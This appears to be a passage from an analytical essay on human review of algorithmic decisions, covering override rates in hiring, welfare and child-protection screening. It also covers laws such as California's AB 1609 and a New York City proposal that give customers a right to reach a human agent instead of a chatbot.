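Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed who benefited. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

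The payments in the experiment probably encouraged this. Participants earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and most would have earned more by always following either AI. They gained nothing by avoiding discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, and monitoring outcomes as well as individual choices.

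In hiring, reviewers may not look at the cases where their review matters most. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined employers that use automated tools to score job applicants. Most considered the tools mere support for a human decision, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of lower-scoring applicants. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on applicants the tool has marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them.

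The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Its test is whether someone with the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision had a real influence on it before it took effect. Successful applicants can therefore get a real review while the rest of the same recruitment round gets none. A manager who reads only the green applications may notice a weak candidate with a high score, but will never see the strong candidates who scored low. The ICO doesn't say how many rejections went unread, so its findings don't show how common the practice is.

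From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on 24 pieces of information. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About 30% were placed in the third profile, for people facing serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Clerks could reject the computer's choice, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

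AlgorithmWatch attributes this mostly to lack of time, but also to clerks' fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Trust in the system doesn't seem to explain it. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work. The Polish case supports Green's conclusion that a formal requirement for human review offers little protection, but it doesn't support the explanation that people can't tell when a machine is wrong.

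### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see whether experienced staff notice wrong outputs in real work. Screeners there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records to rate the risk to the children from 1 to 20. It flags the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and screeners need a supervisor's approval to override the flag.

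For some time, faulty database queries fed the tool zeros instead of the true values, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and what the screeners had done.

| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
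| A mandatory flag that the correct score would not have triggered | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Among cases with the same displayed score, screeners investigated about twice as many of those the tool had underrated as of the others. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have treated these cases alike. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited in that range, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had recognised real problems.

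The screeners also took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after its introduction, but the share investigated among cases that the correct score would have flagged rose from 58% to 71%.

They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Even there, they investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory flag, although some of these may have needed a visit for other reasons. Most of the faulty scores were also close to what the tool should have calculated, and even a correctly calculated score could be wrong about a particular child.

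De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why review worked. Screeners had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still showed the right information even when the tool had read a zero. They had time to do this, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The researchers could not vary these conditions, so their explanation is untested, and they wonder whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

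### Whether to oversee the system instead

Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which a government agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first have to rule out uses that are unacceptable no matter how accurate the system is. Many critics would put police facial recognition in this category. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

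| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to show that this improves decisions. Green suggests testing the combination first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city council approval before departments can use surveillance technology.

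One could object that Green blames people's limitations for failures caused by their working conditions. *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish job centres, found that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology all shape how staff oversee an automated system. The cause matters because an agency can give clerks more time but can't remove their limitations. The screeners in Allegheny County are the best example of what people can do in better conditions. Green acknowledges the study of those screeners, but cites other research in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse.

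The two positions are closer than they look. Green accepts that better design could improve human oversight, and asks agencies to prove that their oversight works before they rely on it. An agency that gives its reviewers good conditions should be able to run that test. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of human control, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

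A more serious difficulty is that institutional oversight could also become a formality. A busy council may approve a long technical report as readily as a clerk approves a profile, and Green concedes that robust public participation remains an open challenge. The proposal also concerns government. Much of the criticism applies equally to private banks and insurers, but they have no elected council, so a regulator would have to take its place.

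Approving a system does not correct its errors in individual cases. A council could rightly approve a mortgage system with a 2% error rate, and an applicant's file could still list a loan she has repaid. Someone would have to look at her evidence to correct the file.

### How to read an override rate

Organisations often have only one figure for human review, the override rate. It combines three things that the organisation doesn't know. If a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer changes a share *h* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones, the override rate is

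*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Very different combinations can produce the same rate. In each row of the next table, a hypothetical reviewer changes 30 of 1,000 outputs, or 3%.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewer | 33 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| Poor system, reviewer who catches only glaring errors | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |
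| Middling system, reviewer who changes outputs at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 124 |

In the last row, review leaves more mistakes than the system made alone, so a high override rate is no better a sign than a low one. US judges often override algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, and Green cites evidence that judges depart from the advice more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. But an override isn't a mistake just because the algorithm would have predicted more accurately. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that risk is only one thing a child-welfare screener has to consider.

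Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with a machine as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its outputs. Frequent agreement is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a set rate of disagreement would make a bad target. Staff who are expected to change 5% of outputs can meet the target by changing correct ones. Green also argues that if an organisation trusts a system only because it expects staff to override the system often, it should improve the system or stop using it.

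The override rate can also miss disagreement when staff work around the algorithm without openly correcting it, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in Poland. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from a German internet research institute, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. They could presumably do this by choosing different answers during the interview, where a question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 preset options. The records would then show agreement with a result that the clerk had steered.

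Planted errors can show whether staff are still checking, and they also give an estimate of *h*. If reviewers rarely change correct outputs, dividing the override rate by *h* gives the system's error rate. Suppose staff override 3% of outputs. If they catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, the system is wrong in about 4% of cases. If they catch only 6, or 15%, it is wrong in about 20%. With so few planted errors, the second estimate is rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%, but even 10% would be alarming. The planted errors also have to be about as hard to spot as real ones, because staff who catch a letter addressed to the wrong person may still miss an outdated debt.

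A blind second review can also reveal changes for the worse. An experienced colleague decides a sample of cases from the original evidence, without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. The organisation then examines the cases where the two reviewers disagree.

Sometimes nobody can say which answer is right. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of fairness in hiring, where the system's provider and the employer may define a fair result differently. They conclude that, for now, expert testimony is the only viable way to prove that automation bias has occurred. But blind review can still show whether the system influences people. Suppose two colleagues accept or refuse the same applications without seeing the system's output, and they disagree on 10% of them. If each differed from the system in only 1% of cases, they could differ from each other in at most 2%. So if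 reviewers who see the output agree with it 99% of the time, the output must be changing some of their decisions. This may be an improvement if the system judges better than they do, but the organisation can no longer count their agreement as independent confirmation.

### What reviewers need

The evidence suggests that review is useful when reviewers have time, independent information, authority and freedom to disagree without a penalty. This evidence comes mostly from comparing settings that differ in many ways, because none of these studies varied the conditions one at a time.

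Polish clerks left the final decision to the computer mainly because they lacked time. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, one person can do about 42 in a seven-hour day, so a recruiter with 600 applicants would need about three working weeks. An employer that can't spare the time could have someone review all applicants with borderline scores and a random sample of those with low ones. It should then treat the remaining rejections as automated and give those applicants the legal protections that follow, instead of claiming that a manager considered every applicant.

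Independent information probably matters most, because without it even a careful reviewer has nothing to compare the output with. It is the clearest difference between the ETH students and the Allegheny screeners. A summary by the same system is a poor substitute for the original records, since it may repeat the system's mistake.

Reviewers also need the power to change the result. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, it had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Formal authority alone isn't enough, as the Polish clerks had it and seldom used it. Reviewers also need to know what they are supposed to correct, which is why the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for guidance on when to override the system.

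The evidence about penalties is the thinnest. Fear of supervisors discouraged Polish clerks from disagreeing with the system, but Allegheny's screeners overrode about a third of mandatory flags even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Requiring approval may do little harm if the supervisor takes the requests seriously. The danger is greater when staff are held responsible for their errors only if they overrode the system. An employer can correct this imbalance by using blind second reviews to judge reviewers' decisions, whether or not they followed the system.

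## The right to reach a person in customer service

Appeals and human review both start from a decision, but many customers never get a decision. An article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *אפשר לדבר עם נציג, לעזאזל!?!*, describes a woman who ordered a tow truck after her father's car accident. The next day, a Friday, she found the car still in the junction, and when she called the insurance company, only a bot answered. Her problem didn't quite fit its menu, so it kept sending her back to the start. She needed to reach someone who could send a truck, but had nothing to appeal because the company had not refused to tow the car.

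A right to reach a person lets customers leave an automated exchange without first showing that anyone has made a mistake. The GDPR's right to human intervention, by contrast, applies after an automated decision with serious effects.

The right also affects the feedback a company gets about its chatbot. If the company counts every chat that ends without a transfer as resolved by the chatbot, customers who give up improve its figures. Managers then have a reason to add sludge that makes agents harder to reach, and still more customers give up. A customer who asks for an agent halfway through a chat at least leaves a sign that the chatbot wasn't helping.

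### California's law

California's governor signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue across the United States. Chatbots can still answer first, but companies can't pass them off as people.

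During regular business hours, every service channel must have a simple way to ask for an agent, such as a menu option or a spoken request. According to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026), a law firm's summary, the company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to book a call that takes place within one business day. Once an agent has answered, the company must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and total hold and transfer time to an hour.

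A company that misses these times hasn't necessarily broken the law. The law treats commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance as good faith, and it excuses delays caused by emergencies and system outages, according to National Law Review. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers may still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law by arguing that a violation of AB 1609 is an unlawful business practice.

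AB 1609 applies only during business hours, so it wouldn't have helped the woman with the abandoned car, who called when the insurer had no agents working. It also exempts consumer reporting agencies, so someone with an error in their credit file can't use it to reach a person at the agency that holds the file. Companies that had no telephone service at the start of 2026 don't have to set one up, though they must offer some other way to reach an agent.

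### New York City's proposal and European rules

New York City's consumer protection agency proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require businesses using automated systems to give customers a one-step route to a person, such as a button or a voice command. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026) reports that businesses could not make customers go through more automated stages or justify their request.

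If a business provided neither this route nor one of the permitted alternatives, the rule would presume that it was deceiving customers. The business could try to rebut the presumption, but the city would have an initial advantage. California's prosecutors, by contrast, may have to argue that a company's efforts were unreasonable.

| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
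| Businesses covered | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Those serving city consumers, with exceptions such as airlines and national banks |
| Route to a person | A simple way to ask on every service channel | One step |
| Time limit | 15 minutes, or a call within one business day | None |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |
| Status | In force from 1 January 2027 | Still a proposal in late November 2026 |

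The lack of a time limit could weaken New York's rule. When no agent is free or the queue is unreasonably long, a business could tell customers how to get help from a person through another channel, such as email or a web form. A company with too few agents might send many customers to those channels.

The record-keeping duty is stricter. Businesses would have to log whether each automated exchange offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next, and keep the logs for three years. An inspector could then see whether customers who asked for a person were transferred or only joined a queue.

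Sources disagree on the hearing date. National Law Review and La Nación's *Mamdani quiere obligar a las empresas a ofrecer atención humana* give 19 November, but Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline. A week after 19 November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) still described the rule as proposed and encouraged companies to comment on such rules before the city finalized them.

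The European Union has a narrower right, which covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, such as an online loan. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, if the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, the consumer can obtain human intervention on request before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Spain's 2025 customer service law goes beyond finance and sets large companies a target of an average wait of three minutes or less for 95% of callers who ask for a person.

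### Whether a time limit makes agents hurry

The California Chamber of Commerce argued in a June letter to state senators that rigid time limits can push agents to put speed before accuracy (CalChamber, 2026). If so, a law meant to free customers from a hurried automated system could connect them to agents who are also rushed.

For example, suppose 60 customers an hour ask a call centre for an agent, and each conversation takes 12 minutes. Twelve agents can just keep up if calls arrive evenly. Eleven agents can handle only 55 calls an hour, so the queue grows by five customers an hour, and after two and three-quarter hours a new caller waits 15 minutes. The company could hire another agent or book some calls for later. It could also tell its agents to finish each call in 11 minutes, which would stop the queue from growing and cost nothing at first.

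Shorter calls save less time if they leave problems unsolved. If cutting a minute from each call leads one customer in 11 to call again, the repeat calls use up all the time saved. But a manager who tracks only waiting times and call lengths may not notice, because each repeat call looks like a call from a new customer served on time.

Supporters can reply that AB 1609 limits how long customers wait, not how long agents talk to them. A company that can't answer in time may book a call instead, and one that follows reasonable standards can miss the 15-minute limit without penalty. The Communications Workers of America, a union, sponsored the bill, so at least one workers' organisation didn't see the time limits as a reason to oppose it. But the union has its own interest in the law, which could protect customer service jobs. The Chamber's letter gives no data on how time limits affect agents,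 and its members would have to pay for hiring more agents.

The objection was stronger against an earlier version of the bill. In March, Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised a five-minute limit on reaching an agent and a ten-minute cap on total hold time. An agent who put a customer on hold to check the original file carefully could have used up most of those ten minutes. The later one-hour limit leaves much more time for such checks.

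However, the law's flexibility makes it easier for companies to excuse delays, so customers can rely less on getting an answer. Companies can probably best prevent hurried calls by keeping the waiting limit out of agents' individual targets and tracking how many customers have to contact them again about the same problem.

### Whether the person can solve the problem

Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that reaching a person will help customers if the company makes that person follow a script or gives them no authority. He also warns that the cost of complying with New York's rule could raise prices. The 2026 Los Angeles Times opinion piece *It's not just you. Being a consumer really has become hellacious* also criticizes companies for taking decision-making power away from service staff.

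When a customer gets a letter attributing a broken television to the electricity supply, an agent who can see only that letter will repeat its explanation. To help, the agent must be able to open the diagnostic report and send the claim back, much as a reviewer needs the power to change a decision.

California's law doesn't clearly require the agent to have authority to resolve the customer's problem. The June version described in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) defined an agent as a person who provides customer service or support, whether or not that person has authority. The Chamber asked whether connecting a customer to any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute limit, or whether the representative must have the skills to deal with the issue. If any representative will do, a company could have someone answer on time and then put the customer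 in another queue. The cap on total hold time would limit this tactic, but a customer could still spend an hour on hold.

Supporters of New York's rule reply that automated systems trap people in repetitive exchanges, give them wrong information and obstruct refunds. Samuel Levine, who heads the city's consumer agency, told reporters that companies had "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). This is a good argument for letting customers leave the automated system, but it doesn't answer Levitin's doubt about the human service they would get instead.

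Under another part of the proposal, the city would treat it as deceptive to advertise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably give people irrelevant or wrong replies. This might cover an agent who can only read from a script, but the standard is hard to apply. Steven Fulop, who leads a New York business group, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem, and the same question arises with a person.

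Customers' accounts suggest that human agents usually help. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) report a two-round survey in which 400 people described a recent exchange with a chatbot or a human agent. Agents had resolved 79% to 87% of the requests, and chatbots 34% to 42%. But more than three quarters of chatbot users waited less than a minute to reach one, compared with between a quarter and a third of those who spoke to an agent.

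These figures are evidence against the strongest form of Levitin's objection, that a powerless person is no better than a machine. But they rely on people's memories, and the two groups may have had different problems. They also describe the agents companies employ now, and a company that hires agents only to meet a legal time limit may give them less training and power.

Even an agent with full authority may start with the chatbot's misunderstanding of a problem. Software suppliers such as Genesys pass the history of the automated exchange to the agent, which saves the customer from explaining the problem again. But a busy agent may accept the chatbot's version even if it is wrong, as people often do with a machine's suggestion. The agent could ask the customer "What were you trying to get done?" before reading the history, which would take a few seconds and might prevent this.

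### Gatekeeper aversion and the order of channels

A chatbot that answers first acts as a gatekeeper, handling some requests and passing the rest to a human agent. Kagan and colleagues found that people avoid such systems even when using them would save time on average, a tendency they call gatekeeper aversion.

In their first experiment, 597 people chose repeatedly between two routes. On one, they queued for a server who always solved the problem. On the other, they were served immediately, but the server might fail, and they then had to queue for a second server. The researchers varied the first server's speed and success rate and the wait after a failure. Participants later had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so choosing a slower route could mean a longer wait.

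Someone who only wanted to save time would have picked the gatekeeper in about 5.5 of every 11 choices. In one version, the researchers removed all labels and uncertainty, so the gatekeeper route always had two stages of known length. Participants still chose it only about 4.4 times in 11, which suggests that people dislike being passed on even when they know it will happen. They chose it even less often when the outcome was uncertain.

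Dislike of machines played a smaller part. Telling participants that the gatekeeper was a chatbot reduced its use further only when the waits were longer. In a separate test where a chatbot and a human agent took equally long and performed equally well, 56 of 113 people chose the human. But in a SurveyMonkey poll cited in Modern Retail's *Customer-service phone lines are getting a second look thanks to AI fatigue*, 79% of Americans strongly preferred a human. People may say they want a human partly because they expect the chatbot to fail.

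Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* cites older figures from the research firm Gartner, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. New York City used these figures to support its proposal.

The difference affects which channel should come first. Suppose a chat takes *b* minutes and succeeds with probability *p*, the queue for an agent takes *w* minutes and the agent needs *s* minutes. Going straight to the agent takes *w* + *s* minutes. Starting with the chatbot takes on average

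*b* + (1 − *p*)(*w* + *s*),

so it saves time only if *b* is less than *p*(*w* + *s*). The next table uses Gartner's success rates with invented times of 4 minutes for the chat, 10 for the queue and 5 for the agent. In its last column, customers join the queue when they open the chat, so they have only 6 minutes left to wait if the chatbot fails.

| | Agent first | Chatbot first | Chatbot first, with a place in the queue |
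|---|---|---|---|
| Billing dispute (17% resolved) | 15.0 minutes | 16.5 minutes | 13.1 minutes |
| Return or cancellation (58% resolved) | 15.0 minutes | 10.3 minutes | 8.6 minutes |

With these times, a chatbot has to resolve at least 27% of requests before it saves customers time on average. Sending everyone to the chatbot first helps people returning a pair of shoes but delays people disputing a charge. When the chatbot fails, the customer spends 19 minutes instead of 15, unless they have kept a place in the queue.

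Giving people a quick way out of a chatbot could therefore make them more willing to try one. Participants chose the gatekeeper more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. Kagan and colleagues used their results to model a call centre in which customers whose chatbot had failed waited 10% less than those who went straight to an agent. More customers tried the chatbot first, and the maximum saving in staffing costs ranged from 11.5% to 14.7%, depending on how capable the chatbot was. These savings are model estimates, and the stages in the experiments averaged 20 or 40 seconds, far shorter than many real queues.

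Showing people the average total time for each route also raised chatbot use, by up to 20 percentage points, when the waits were longer. With shorter waits, people used the chatbot more if it told them when it couldn't solve a problem instead of always offering a solution.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill *HB3653* would require businesses to offer a person at the start of a call or text exchange. That would suit billing disputes, but gatekeeper aversion suggests that many people with simple requests would also choose an agent, even when the chatbot would be faster. This would lengthen the queue for everyone, including callers with urgent problems. A company could instead ask what the call is about, send disputes and emergencies straight to an agent, and let everyone else try the chatbot while keeping their place in the queue for an agent. Callers who answer "something else" should also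 reach a person, so that the question doesn't become another menu to get stuck in.

### Measuring the effect

AB 1609 isn't in force and New York's rule is still a proposal, so nobody can have measured their effects on customers yet. The survey and experiments suggest that access to a person will help, but they don't show how companies will respond to a legal duty.

One way to find out would be to compare companies just above California's $500 million revenue threshold with those just below it, before and after January 2027. Researchers would need to know how many customers asked for an agent, how long the conversations lasted, and how many customers came back with the same problem. If calls became shorter and repeat contacts rose, the Chamber would have been right about rushed calls. If calls stayed the same length but agents solved few of the problems, Levitin's objection would be more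 serious.

New York's logs would show whether a customer reached a person, but not whether that person solved the problem. The city could find out by having businesses ask a random sample of customers a week later whether they still needed help.
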